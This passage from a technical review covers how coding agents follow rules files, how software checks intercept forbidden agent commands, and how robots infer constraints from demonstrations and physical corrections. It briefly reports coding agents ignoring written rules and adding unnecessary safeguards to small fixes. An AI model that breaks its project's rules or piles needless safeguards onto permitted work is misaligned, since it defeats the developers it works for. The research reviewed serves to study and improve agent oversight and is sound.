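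The evidence for any single rule is thin, since half the rules had three or fewer relevant commits. But the split remained among rules with at least five. About three in ten of the test programs checked by hand did not measure the rule correctly, which is a more serious problem. The pass-or-fail scoring may also exaggerate the split. If a rule covers every function in a commit, an agent that follows it in nine functions out of ten can still fail.

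An agent may also comply with a rule because it would have done the same thing anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this from compliance caused by the rule. They gave 12 models 60 multi-step coding tasks and scored their compliance with 256 rules. To find out what agents do by default, they ran tasks with the rule removed, and used human judgment where these runs were inconclusive. The models obeyed 72.1–85.9% of the rules overall but only 66.1–78.6% of those that went against the default, and every model did worse on those rules.

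An AI judge took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and a replacement judge agreed with it only 62% of the time, so the exact scores are uncertain. The pattern is more reliable, because it also appeared for every model among the verdicts that needed no AI judge, where the average gap was 13 points instead of about 6. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the test, has since had stronger successors, but the result still suggests which rules to write first. A rule about something agents already do reliably adds little, while a rule against a habit, such as adding unnecessary safeguards to a small fix, is more useful but also more likely to fail.

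McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by chance, so default behaviour could not be mistaken for compliance. The rule required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. In sessions without a rules file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions in all, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied the rules file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

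None of these had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. It was 67.7% with the rule first and 61.8% with the rule last, a difference that could easily be chance. The task mattered far more, with agents following the rule in 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page but in 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar.

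This experiment gives little support to the common advice that developers should keep rules files short and put important rules in a particular place. But it tracked only one simple rule surrounded by other text, so it does not show that an agent can obey 500 lines of rules at once.

### Turning rules into checks

If an agent ignores a written rule, a team can use software to check for violations. *ContextCov* creates these checks by first splitting the rules file into separate rules, keeping the headings above each one so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and another writes a program to check it. Some of these programs inspect the code or the connections between its parts, and others intercept commands. When an agent tries to run a forbidden command, it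 gets an error message with the rule and instructions for what to do instead.

Sharma tested the system on 300 real bug reports from 12 projects, using three set-ups. In all three, the agent ran on GPT-5.2 and had the project's rules file. The first added nothing else, the second added an AI reviewer that criticized each patch, and the third added the compiled checks. The reviewer and the checks could each trigger up to five rounds of corrections.

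| Set-up | Patches with no breach found | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file and AI reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules file and compiled checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks eliminated every breach they could detect in command use and architecture, and the remaining breaches all concerned the code itself. Intercepting commands is especially useful for process constraints because it happens before a command runs and works even when a breach would leave no trace in the files.

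However, the comparison favours the compiled checks, because they both guided the agent and scored its work. The checks can also be wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code. The low figure for the AI reviewer is doubtful too. *ContextCov* gives the same count, 151 of 300 patches, whether the checks or the reviewer did the scoring, so the two measures may have been mixed up.

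Someone also has to review the compiled checks, and a rule such as "do not reach into another component's settings" still needs judgment. For such rules, the system uses a language model and issues a warning instead of blocking the agent. In the discount example, it would likewise make sense to block edits to old migrations but only warn about large patches.

### Rule-following and task success

Studies disagree about whether rules files help agents complete tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no significant improvement, even though agents followed the instructions well and did more testing and exploring as a result. According to a summary by Voria and colleagues, files written by a language model slightly lowered success, files written by developers slightly raised it, and costs rose by about 20%. But they also cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents ran for 28.6% less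 time and used 16.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) when a project had an AGENTS.md file.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the files contain. A map of the project might save an agent some searching, while an instruction to run every test takes extra time. Ghimire and Damian mention a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", a rule that would have suited the discount fix.

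Task success is a poor indicator of whether an agent obeyed the rules. In Sharma's experiment, agents that had only the rules file produced 159 successful patches, 49 of which broke at least one rule. Of their 201 patches with no detected breach, 55% fixed the bug, compared with 49% of patches with a detected breach.

The migration rule, for example, was not meant to help the agent fix the discount. A rules file can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't change the success rate, as long as the agent obeys it and the extra cost is acceptable.

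### How written rules fail

The most basic failure is that nobody wrote the constraint down. The usual sign is that a reviewer objects to a patch but can't point to a rule that forbids it. Developers who add rules only after mistakes accept at least one breach of each constraint. A breach is fine for coding style but not for deleting data. Rules about actions that are hard to undo need to be in the file before the agent starts.

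An agent can also apply a rule too literally, keeping to its wording while defeating its purpose, as with the shared function. Examples can cause a similar problem. When the test programs generated by Voria and colleagues were wrong, the most common reason was that they treated an example in the rule, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. Agents may make the same mistake and apply the rule too narrowly. Giving two quite different examples makes it clearer that neither is the whole rule.

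Rules can conflict, especially in files that people keep adding to. When an agent follows one rule in some sessions and the opposite rule in others, that can be a sign of a conflict. The conflict in McMillan's experiment did little harm, though others may turn out differently. Compliance was 64.1% when a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and 63.7% when it didn't. In a small pilot for *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's instructions. Rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the project's rules file and the user's request tied for the highest priority, ahead of rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. The pilot used only four pairs of conflicting rules and older models, but it suggests that a user can't count on a new request to override the rules file. It is safer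 to delete the old rule or say which one takes priority.

In a long session, an agent may follow a rule at first and then stop. With each additional function that McMillan's agents wrote, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, a rule that an agent follows 80% of the time would drop to about 69% ten functions later. Compliance did not decline overall on one of the three longer tasks, but on the analytics page it fell in one type of file from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. Meanwhile, reviewers should check the end of a long piece of work as well as the beginning. The migration rule helps because it requires the agent to check its work before it finishes.

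Finally, a rule may no longer match the project, or may never have matched it. Ghimire and Damian compared rules files from 3,346 projects with the code. The files' descriptions of where things are had an estimated error rate of only 2.2%. But of 184 rules about which parts of a system may use which others, 33 were already broken when written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such rules describe the system the team wants, so they conflict with the existing code, which an agent also learns from. A team can catch this by testing a new rule on the existing project first. If old code breaks the rule, the team can fix the code, list it as an exception or reconsider the rule.

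## Showing the constraint by demonstration

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives tailgating as an example of behaviour that is hard to define formally. The right gap depends on speed, weather and traffic, and few drivers could write a formula for it, but a recording of their driving contains the gaps they kept.

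A demonstration shows only what the demonstrator did, so the learner has to infer what they were avoiding. The usual clue is a better option they passed up. Suppose a developer needs a new database column. Adding a line to an old migration file would take a minute, but the developer spends ten minutes writing a new migration file. If the learner knows that the developer likes to finish quickly, the extra nine minutes suggest that something rules out the quicker way.

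In inverse constraint learning, the learner starts with demonstrations, and usually the reward, and looks for a constraint that explains the behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applied the idea to robots. The program generates paths with a higher reward than the demonstrated one and treats them all as unsafe, assuming the demonstrator would otherwise have taken one. It then looks for a forbidden region that blocks all of these paths but no demonstrated path. Usually many regions fit, so the learner also needs a way to rank them.

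### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They use the same noisy-choice formula as Jeon and colleagues:

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

Here ξ is a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task, and R(ξ) is its total reward. C is a candidate set of banned situations and actions, and β again measures the demonstrator's reliability. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all trajectories that C allows. The likelihood of several independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

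A ban removes trajectories from Z(C), so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. The best-fitting constraint is therefore the one that removes as much probability as possible from trajectories nobody took, without removing any that somebody did. The algorithm searches for it in steps:

1. Describe the task with its known reward and without the unknown constraint.
2. List the candidate bans. Each covers one situation, one action or one feature, such as "edits an old migration file".
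3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
4. For each remaining candidate, calculate how probable it is that the demonstrator would have violated it if it were not in force. Choose the candidate with the highest probability.
5. Measure how much closer the new ban brings the predicted behaviour to the demonstrations. If the improvement is no greater than a chosen threshold, leave the ban out and stop. Otherwise, keep it, recalculate the probabilities and return to step 4.

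The measure in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_D(ξ) ln[ P_D(ξ) / P(ξ | C) ]

P_D(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero when the predictions match the demonstrations exactly. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1. They avoided a threshold on the likelihood itself because the likelihood shrinks with more demonstrations, even if people behave the same way.

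Adding bans one at a time may miss the best combination, but the first two bans chosen this way cover at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would cover. The guarantee never falls below 63%, however many bans the algorithm adds.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. False bans increased with lower thresholds and decreased with more demonstrations.

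They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They had derived the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three free squares and missed some that the obstacle covered. A lower threshold could have caught the missed squares, but it would have risked banning more free ones.

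Step 3 makes the method fragile because a single violation rules out the true constraint. If one commit in a project's history edits an old migration file, the learner can never infer the migration rule, even if a hundred other commits respect it.

The formula is also exact only when actions have predictable results. A demonstrator may stay well away from a cliff edge because they might slip, even though the ground near it is not off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to such cases by estimating the demonstrator's risk tolerance along with the constraint.

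### How the best fit can ban a harmless route

A small example shows how this method overgeneralizes. Three routes lead to a goal, one with 4 steps and two with 6 steps each. The reward is minus the length and β is 1, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−length). Three demonstrations all follow the same 6-step route.

With no constraint, the probability of that route is exp(−6) / [exp(−4) + 2 exp(−6)], or about 0.107. The likelihood of all three demonstrations is 0.107 cubed, about 0.0012. Each ban raises it:

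| Routes off limits | Probability of the demonstrated route | Likelihood of three demonstrations | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.0012 | 2.24 |
| The 4-step route | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| The 4-step route and the other 6-step route | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The demonstrations strongly support a ban on the 4-step route, because without one they would occur by chance only about 1 time in 800. The best-fitting answer also bans the other 6-step route, which may be harmless. The support for that ban is weak, because if both 6-step routes were open, three demonstrations chosen at random would all follow the same one a quarter of the time.

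The stopping rule does not prevent the mistake, because the first ban lowers the divergence by 1.55 and the second by 0.69, both well above the threshold of 0.1. A single demonstration would produce the same two bans, because the divergence depends on the proportion of demonstrations that follow each route, not on how many there are.

The same thing can happen in software. If a project has two equivalent commands for running its tests and every recorded fix happens to use the same one, an agent that learns this way will conclude that the other is forbidden.

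Scobee and Sastry assume that every set of constraints is equally plausible before any demonstrations. A different starting assumption can avoid the error. In the example, the second ban raises the likelihood by a factor of eight, so a learner that initially considered the ban 20 times less plausible than leaving the route open would still leave it open. Scobee and Sastry suggest penalizing larger sets of constraints or using a library of plausible ones, but someone has to choose the penalty or write the library.

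### Constraint learning as a game

A robot that moves continuously or an agent that can type any command has too many possible trajectories to list. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) avoids listing them by using two competing algorithms. One searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, and the other searches for a constraint that separates this behaviour from the expert's.

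They write J(π, f) for the average total of a quantity f that a policy π collects over the whole task:

J(π, f) = E[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

As before, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The problem is then:

minimize over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

subject to: J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for every c in F

π_E is the expert's policy, r is the known reward, c is a possible cost function, and F is the set of cost functions that the learner will consider. In words, the learner should earn as much as it can without incurring more cost than the expert under any constraint in F. Turning the limit into a penalty with weight λ, as in the earlier constrained decision problem, gives the game:

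max over c in F and λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The algorithms take turns. In round i, the policy player finds the policy πᵢ with the highest reward whose cost under the current constraint cᵢ is no higher than the expert's. The constraint player then chooses the next constraint:

cᵢ₊₁ = the c in F that maximizes the average over j ≤ i of [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)], minus Ω(c)

This constraint assigns high costs to what the learner's policies have done so far and low costs to what the expert did. The term Ω(c) keeps the constraint from changing too sharply between rounds. At the end, the program keeps the constraint that does best on held-out data.

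In the three-route example, the policy player first takes the 4-step route. The expert never used it, so the constraint player penalizes it. The policy player now has two equally good routes. If it tries both, as many algorithms do to encourage exploration, the constraint player can still improve its score by penalizing the one the expert didn't use, so the game bans the same harmless route.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the constraints will produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more. This holds as long as F contains the true constraint, even if the learner never finds it. The guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, however. A robot that wrongly avoids the other 6-step route can still do that task well, but it will fail at a new task that requires the route.

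### When demonstrations can identify a constraint

A constraint is identifiable if enough demonstrations of a certain kind would leave only one candidate. Kim and colleagues give a very demanding condition that guarantees this. The learner needs as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action. Each policy must be the best possible for its task, none can be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning more reward. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves from each has 400 combinations, so the condition requires 400 such policies. Kim and colleagues therefore regard full identification as too strong a goal. A robot only needs to know the constraint in the places it will go to do its tasks.

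They also assume that the learner knows the reward. If the people on the 6-step route wanted shade rather than fewer steps, they gave up nothing by taking it, and a ban isn't needed to explain their choice. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with demonstrators who want different things. Its algorithm groups similar trajectories, learns a separate reward for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. If the people in a hurry and the people looking for shade both avoid the short route, a ban becomes a better explanation.

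Another way to cope with an unknown reward is to treat everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and allow the robot only to combine demonstrated behaviours. Kim and colleagues credit this approach to Lindner and colleagues and note that it can perform very badly on a new task.

Even an ideal learner may infer a different rule from the one a person would state. According to Yang and Sibai, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the learned constraint covers the failure itself and every situation from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding it.

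The difference matters when someone transfers the constraint to another machine. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck 30 metres ahead. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, but one that brakes at half that rate needs 50. The stated rule "do not hit the truck" applies to both cars, but a constraint learned from the first would permit this situation, in which the second would crash.

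### Demonstrating several tasks

If a harmless route looks off limits because no demonstrated task needed it, one solution is to demonstrate tasks that do. In the three-route example, demonstrating a single errand to somewhere along the other 6-step route would show that the route is allowed.

Kim and colleagues extended their game to several tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint. They tested it with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside one, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. Each of the ten tasks began at the top or bottom left and ended at a different square in the right-hand column.

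With demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them also failed, whether the researchers averaged the ten constraints or took the strictest one at each point. When the learner used all ten sets of demonstrations together, it recovered approximately the right maze.

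This supports demonstrating varied tasks instead of repeating one, but a maze is a favourable case because the learner was given each task's reward and the demonstrations came from an algorithm that already had the locations of the walls. Different jobs may also have different constraints. If a team allows untested patches in prototypes but not in its payment system, its demonstrations would give the learner conflicting evidence about the payment rule.

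### Choosing demonstrations that test the constraint

A demonstration provides evidence of a constraint only if the constraint changes what the demonstrator does, as the missed diagonal move shows. Researchers say such a constraint binds. The migration rule doesn't bind in most bug fixes, so they provide no evidence about it. A learner can deal with this by choosing which tasks to see demonstrated.

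Suppose that in the three-route example, the 4-step route is off limits and the other route to the goal takes 5 steps instead of 6. If the 5-step route is open, a demonstrator will take the 6-step route about 27% of the time, and three in a row will do so only about 2% of the time. When both routes took 6 steps, the same three choices had a probability of 12.5%. So three demonstrations are much stronger evidence of a ban when the avoided route would have been better.

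*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates the choice of demonstrations. The program keeps a map of where the constraint probably lies and how uncertain each part is. It finds an uncertain point on the estimated boundary, then selects a start and a goal on either side, so that the shortest safe path is likely to run along the boundary at that point. It adds the new demonstration to the map and repeats the process.

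In simulations of a simple wheeled vehicle, this method correctly classified 99.6–100% of test points as safe or unsafe for three differently shaped obstacles, compared with 94.9–99.1% when the start and goal were random. For a simulated drone and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, it classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for the random method. Most of the random method's extra mistakes on the vehicle tasks were near the obstacle's edges, where a robot trying to take a short route is likely to go.

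An optimization program produced the demonstrations in these simulations, always taking a locally shortest path. People leave themselves more room, so their paths would reveal the boundary less precisely. Still, a team could use the idea without the mathematics. To teach an agent the migration rule, a developer could record a task in which editing an old file would be the quickest solution. But someone has to suspect that the constraint exists before choosing such a task. Qiu and colleagues' program searches a space with only a few dimensions, whereas a software project has no comparable space of possible constraints to search.

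### Learning without examples of violations

Good demonstrations contain no violations, so the learner sees only examples of acceptable behaviour. Collecting examples of violations can be dangerous with a real robot or expensive with a live database.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing examples of violations in simulation. Their program first uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot's actions change its situation. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the actions, and predicts the result. If the altered version would have received more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward the robot could get afterwards, the program treats it as a probable violation.

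Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound if the expert's behaviour was the best the constraint allows and the predictions are exact. A better alternative must then break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have done better by taking it. The proof does not show which step was the violation, so the program raises the average estimated cost over the whole stretch, which can make some permitted steps look like violations.

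In four simulated mazes, the researchers compared the inferred forbidden region with the true one. The overlap, as a share of the two regions' combined area, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main competing method, even though ICSDICE had extra data that could include violations. A planner navigating with the learned constraints broke the true constraint in 4–9% of time steps with the new method, compared with 14–21% with ICSDICE. Across five more complex simulated robots, violations fell by 35–97%, though three of the robots also earned less reward.

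The main risk is that the expert did not behave optimally. In a separate test, the researchers gave the learner the form of the constraint and one demonstration, so it had to find only the position of a boundary. It estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, when the true position was −3 for both. The second robot's demonstrations also fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well.

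People often miss better options for reasons unrelated to a constraint. A developer who doesn't know that the project has a function for rounding prices may write a new one. A learner that assumes the developer always finds the best solution would infer that the existing function is off limits. Such errors would be common in a large project, where nobody knows all the code.

### Constraints on order and timing

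Many process constraints concern the order of the work, such as "reproduce the bug before you change the code". A penalty that depends only on the current situation and action can't express this, because the same edit is acceptable only after a test has reproduced the bug.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints of this kind as formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The coding rule would be "no edits until the bug has been reproduced". The method uses the two-player game, but the constraint player now evolves a population of formulas by combining and altering them. A formula scores zero if any demonstration breaks it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learner's past attempts that it rules out, with a penalty for long formulas.

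In one task, a simulated agent had to stay away from red areas at all times and from blue areas until it had reached a green one. After 20 demonstrations, the method produced a formula with nearly the same meaning. For example, the formula's minimum distance from red areas was 0.205, and the true value was 0.2. A person can also easily read and correct such a formula, which is much harder with a constraint stored in a neural network.

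The robot was less successful at following the formula in new surroundings. In a simulated task that involved sliding a peg into a shallow hole, it broke the true constraint in 63.3% of attempts when the hole was tilted much further than in training. Most of the violations were small, and the other methods did worse. Much of the trouble seems to come from the training method, which lets the robot trade small violations for reward, rather than from errors in the learned formula. When Cho and colleagues looked only at attempts that fully obeyed four of the learned formulas, an average of 7.8% broke the true constraint.

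A real robot arm also inserted the peg into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees after learning the constraint from simulated holes tilted by no more than 10 degrees. The researchers reported no success rate for these trials. They gave the learner the relevant measurements, such as the distance between the peg and the hole. In a software project, the learner would need to know to track whether the bug has been reproduced, and the demonstrations alone may not make that clear.

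### Demonstrators who could not do better

Sometimes a demonstrator doesn't take a better option because they can't. A joystick may move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so the recorded movements are slow and angular. A learner that interprets every missed opportunity as a prohibition would conclude that diagonal movement is forbidden.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) make the opposite assumption in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. Their robot learns from the demonstrations what progress towards the goal looks like, and ignores which actions the person used. A situation scores higher the closer it is to the end of a demonstration, and the robot earns a reward for moving to higher-scoring situations. It can then explore for itself. When it passes through unfamiliar situations between two whose scores it can estimate confidently, it fills in the missing scores.

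On a small grid, the demonstrations used only horizontal and vertical moves, but the robot could also move diagonally. Of the methods the researchers compared, only theirs found the diagonal shortcut. A real robot arm using their method picked up an object in 12 seconds, while one that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100.

This works because the restrictions applied to the joystick, not the robot. But people also move a robot arm slowly to avoid frightening someone nearby, or keep it level to avoid spilling a drink. If the reward measures only progress towards the goal, it favours dropping those constraints along with the joystick's limits. In both cases the demonstrations contain only slow, careful movements, and they don't show whether the joystick or the task was the reason for them.

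A learner that knows about the joystick can avoid the problem and still infer constraints. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, Z(C) should include only the trajectories that the demonstrator could have produced. If the joystick couldn't move diagonally, trajectories with diagonal moves drop out of the sum, and their absence from the demonstrations is no evidence about whether such moves are forbidden. The person can describe this limit in one sentence, such as "the joystick moves one axis at a time".

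### Tacit constraints and accidents

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) argues that when a constraint has become part of an expert's skill, a learner can only infer it from what the expert does. Demonstrations can convey exact amounts, such as how hard to press or how much space to leave, where a person might only say "firmly" or "not too close". They also show how several constraints work together in a real task.

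In a demonstration, accidental patterns look the same as constraints. If a developer always edits the tests before the code, it may be because the team requires it, because the developer learned to work that way, or because the recorded fixes happened to suit that order. The recordings would look the same in all three cases. More recordings can make chance an unlikely explanation, since ten people choosing at random between two equal routes would all pick the same one only about once in 500 times. But a habit can be as regular as a rule, so another hundred recordings of the same developer would not show which one it was.

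Yang and Sibai describe the same problem for a robot that learns from an expert. If the expert avoids some safe situations for reasons of their own, the learner adds them to the constraint. The experiments above do little to show how often this would happen with people, because many of the demonstrations came from software that seeks the best route and doesn't avoid safe situations out of habit.

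A learner can make up for this by being more or less cautious, but either choice can cause problems. Papadopoulos and Vouros discuss methods that estimate how likely each step is to be acceptable and multiply these estimates together. A plan of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being acceptable, then has only a 37% chance overall, so the learner rejects almost anything new. A large enough reward can also lead the learner to take a step that it estimates has no more than a 50% chance of being acceptable. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose judging each step separately, so that an agent in an unfamiliar situation still has an incentive to return to situations it has seen.

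Demonstrations by different people help the learner tell a rule from a habit, because people are less likely to share a habit than a rule, although colleagues trained in the same way may share both. Tasks in which the behavior gets in the way also help, since people are more willing to give up a habit than to break a rule. If neither is available, the learner can propose the option nobody has demonstrated and see whether the demonstrator objects.

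## Correcting the system while it works

A correction gives the learner evidence about behaviour that nobody would have demonstrated. People can correct a system while it works by pushing a robot arm, taking over its controls, pressing a stop button, or saying or typing what is wrong. A stop shows only that the person prefers no action to the current one. A push also shows which direction would be better. Someone who takes over gives a short demonstration that starts from the learner's mistake, and someone who speaks or types can name what they care about. With a coding agent, a developer can halt the run, undo an edit, finish the work by hand or type "leave the old migration files alone".

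### How a push becomes a preference

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence of what the person wants.

Their robot judges a path by its features, which are measurable properties such as how close the arm stays to the table. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

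R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and θ is the list of weights. A positive weight makes the robot seek more of a feature, and a negative weight makes it seek less. The robot plans the path with the highest total under its current weights, so a push suggests that the weights are wrong. It learns from the push in four steps:

1. It bends its planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push, smoothly and with the start and end fixed. The result, ξ_H, is its guess at the path the person wanted.
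2. It assumes that the person makes a noisy choice, as in the model of Jeon and colleagues. The probability of ξ_H is proportional to exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²). The second term reflects effort, because people avoid making a bigger change than they need, and λ sets how much they mind.
3. An exact probability would require a sum over every path the person could have chosen. An approximation replaces this sum with the reward of the planned path, so the evidence for any set of weights becomes θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)], the amount by which the corrected path beats the planned one.
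4. It looks for weights that make this amount large without moving far from the old weights. That means maximizing θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α.

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The weight on a feature goes up if the corrected path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less. The number α sets how far a single push can move the weights. The robot then replans the rest of its path.

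Changing the weights has a wider effect than changing the path. In a simulation where the person wanted a cup of coffee kept away from a laptop, a robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that changed only its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path.

Losey and colleagues also tested the method with ten people and a real arm that carried a cup. The robot began with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. People spent less time and used less force correcting the robot that learned than one that only yielded to their pushes, and the learning robot's paths were closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 and the other robot at 1.7, but they did not find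 the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode". The researchers had chosen the right behaviour and shown it to participants beforehand, so the study tested whether people could convey a known preference, not whether corrections would reveal a tacit one.

### When a push changes more than the person meant

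Pushing an arm with seven joints in exactly one way is difficult. Suppose a robot carries coffee too high above a table. It already knows that it should keep the cup upright, so its weight on tilt is negative, but it gives no weight to staying close to the table. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tips the cup. With α set to 1, the numbers might look like this:

| | Closeness to the table | Tilt of the cup |
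|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.3 |
| Value on the planned path | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value on the corrected path | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Difference | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Weight after the plain update | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Weight after updating one feature | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The plain update teaches the robot to stay low, but it also turns the robot's penalty for tilting the coffee into a reward. The person then has to correct the robot again to restore the penalty, which was right to begin with.

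Losey and colleagues solve this by assuming that each push is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if each weight changed, then pick the feature that best explains the push. That is too slow while the arm is moving, so the method assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.5 and tilt by 0.4, so the robot updates only the closeness weight. The comparison makes sense only if the features are on similar scales.

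The assumption can also fail. If the push had lowered the arm by 0.3 and tilted the cup by 0.4, the robot would have updated only the tilt weight, even though the person meant to lower the arm and tilted the cup by accident. If the person meant to change two features, the robot learns only one and needs another push to learn the other. Features can also be linked, so that nobody can change one without changing the other.

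In simulations, a clumsy person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the plain update and 3.56 when the robot updated one feature at a time. With a perfectly precise person, the two methods behaved identically.

Results were more mixed in a study with 12 people. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights than the plain update. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt weight closer to its correct value but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo their own corrections, but they did not spend significantly less time or force on correcting the robot. The method seems most useful when several features need correcting.

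### Corrections that make sense only together

Both update rules interpret each push separately, which fails when a person has to make things temporarily worse. In an experiment in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong end of a table. A person can move only one arm at a time, so pushing one towards the correct end squeezes or stretches the bag until the person moves the other to restore its shape. A robot that considers the first push in isolation infers that the person doesn't care about the bag.

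Their robot instead scores each possible set of weights against all K corrections so far:

D(θ) = Σᵢ δᴷ⁻ⁱ θ · Φ(ξᵢ) − κ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²

Here ξᵢ is the path after correction i, and aᵢ is the force the person used. The factor δ gives earlier paths less influence, and κ sets the penalty for effort. The robot compares D(θ) with the highest score a person with those weights could have reached in the same number of corrections. If D(θ) is much lower, the weights become less plausible. A temporary squeeze is therefore evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag, but much weaker evidence once the next push corrects it.

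Nine people corrected the real arms five times each, and the robot had to infer which of three sets of preferences they were expressing. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it considered only the final path, and 31%, about chance, when it considered each push separately. The results varied a lot between participants, and a robot at home would not have a list of three candidates to choose from. In a separate simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. The order of corrections matters mainly when the person can't fix everything at once.

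Similarly, a developer working with a coding agent might undo half of a rewrite, see the tests fail, and restore part of it. An agent that learned from each step separately would conclude that the developer wanted the tests to fail.

### When the robot has no feature for the complaint

Every method so far assumes the robot already measures whatever the person cares about. Suppose it measures only its height above the table, and the person twists the arm to straighten a tilted cup. The twist also moves the arm slightly up or down. With the plain update, the robot attributes the whole correction to height, because it measures nothing else. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues show in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that the robot then learns height preferences the person never had, and its path starts to oscillate.

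They look for a clue in how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. Someone who wants something else may also lower it, but with a lot of force that does nothing for the height. The robot calculates the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same feature values, and compares it with the actual push, u:

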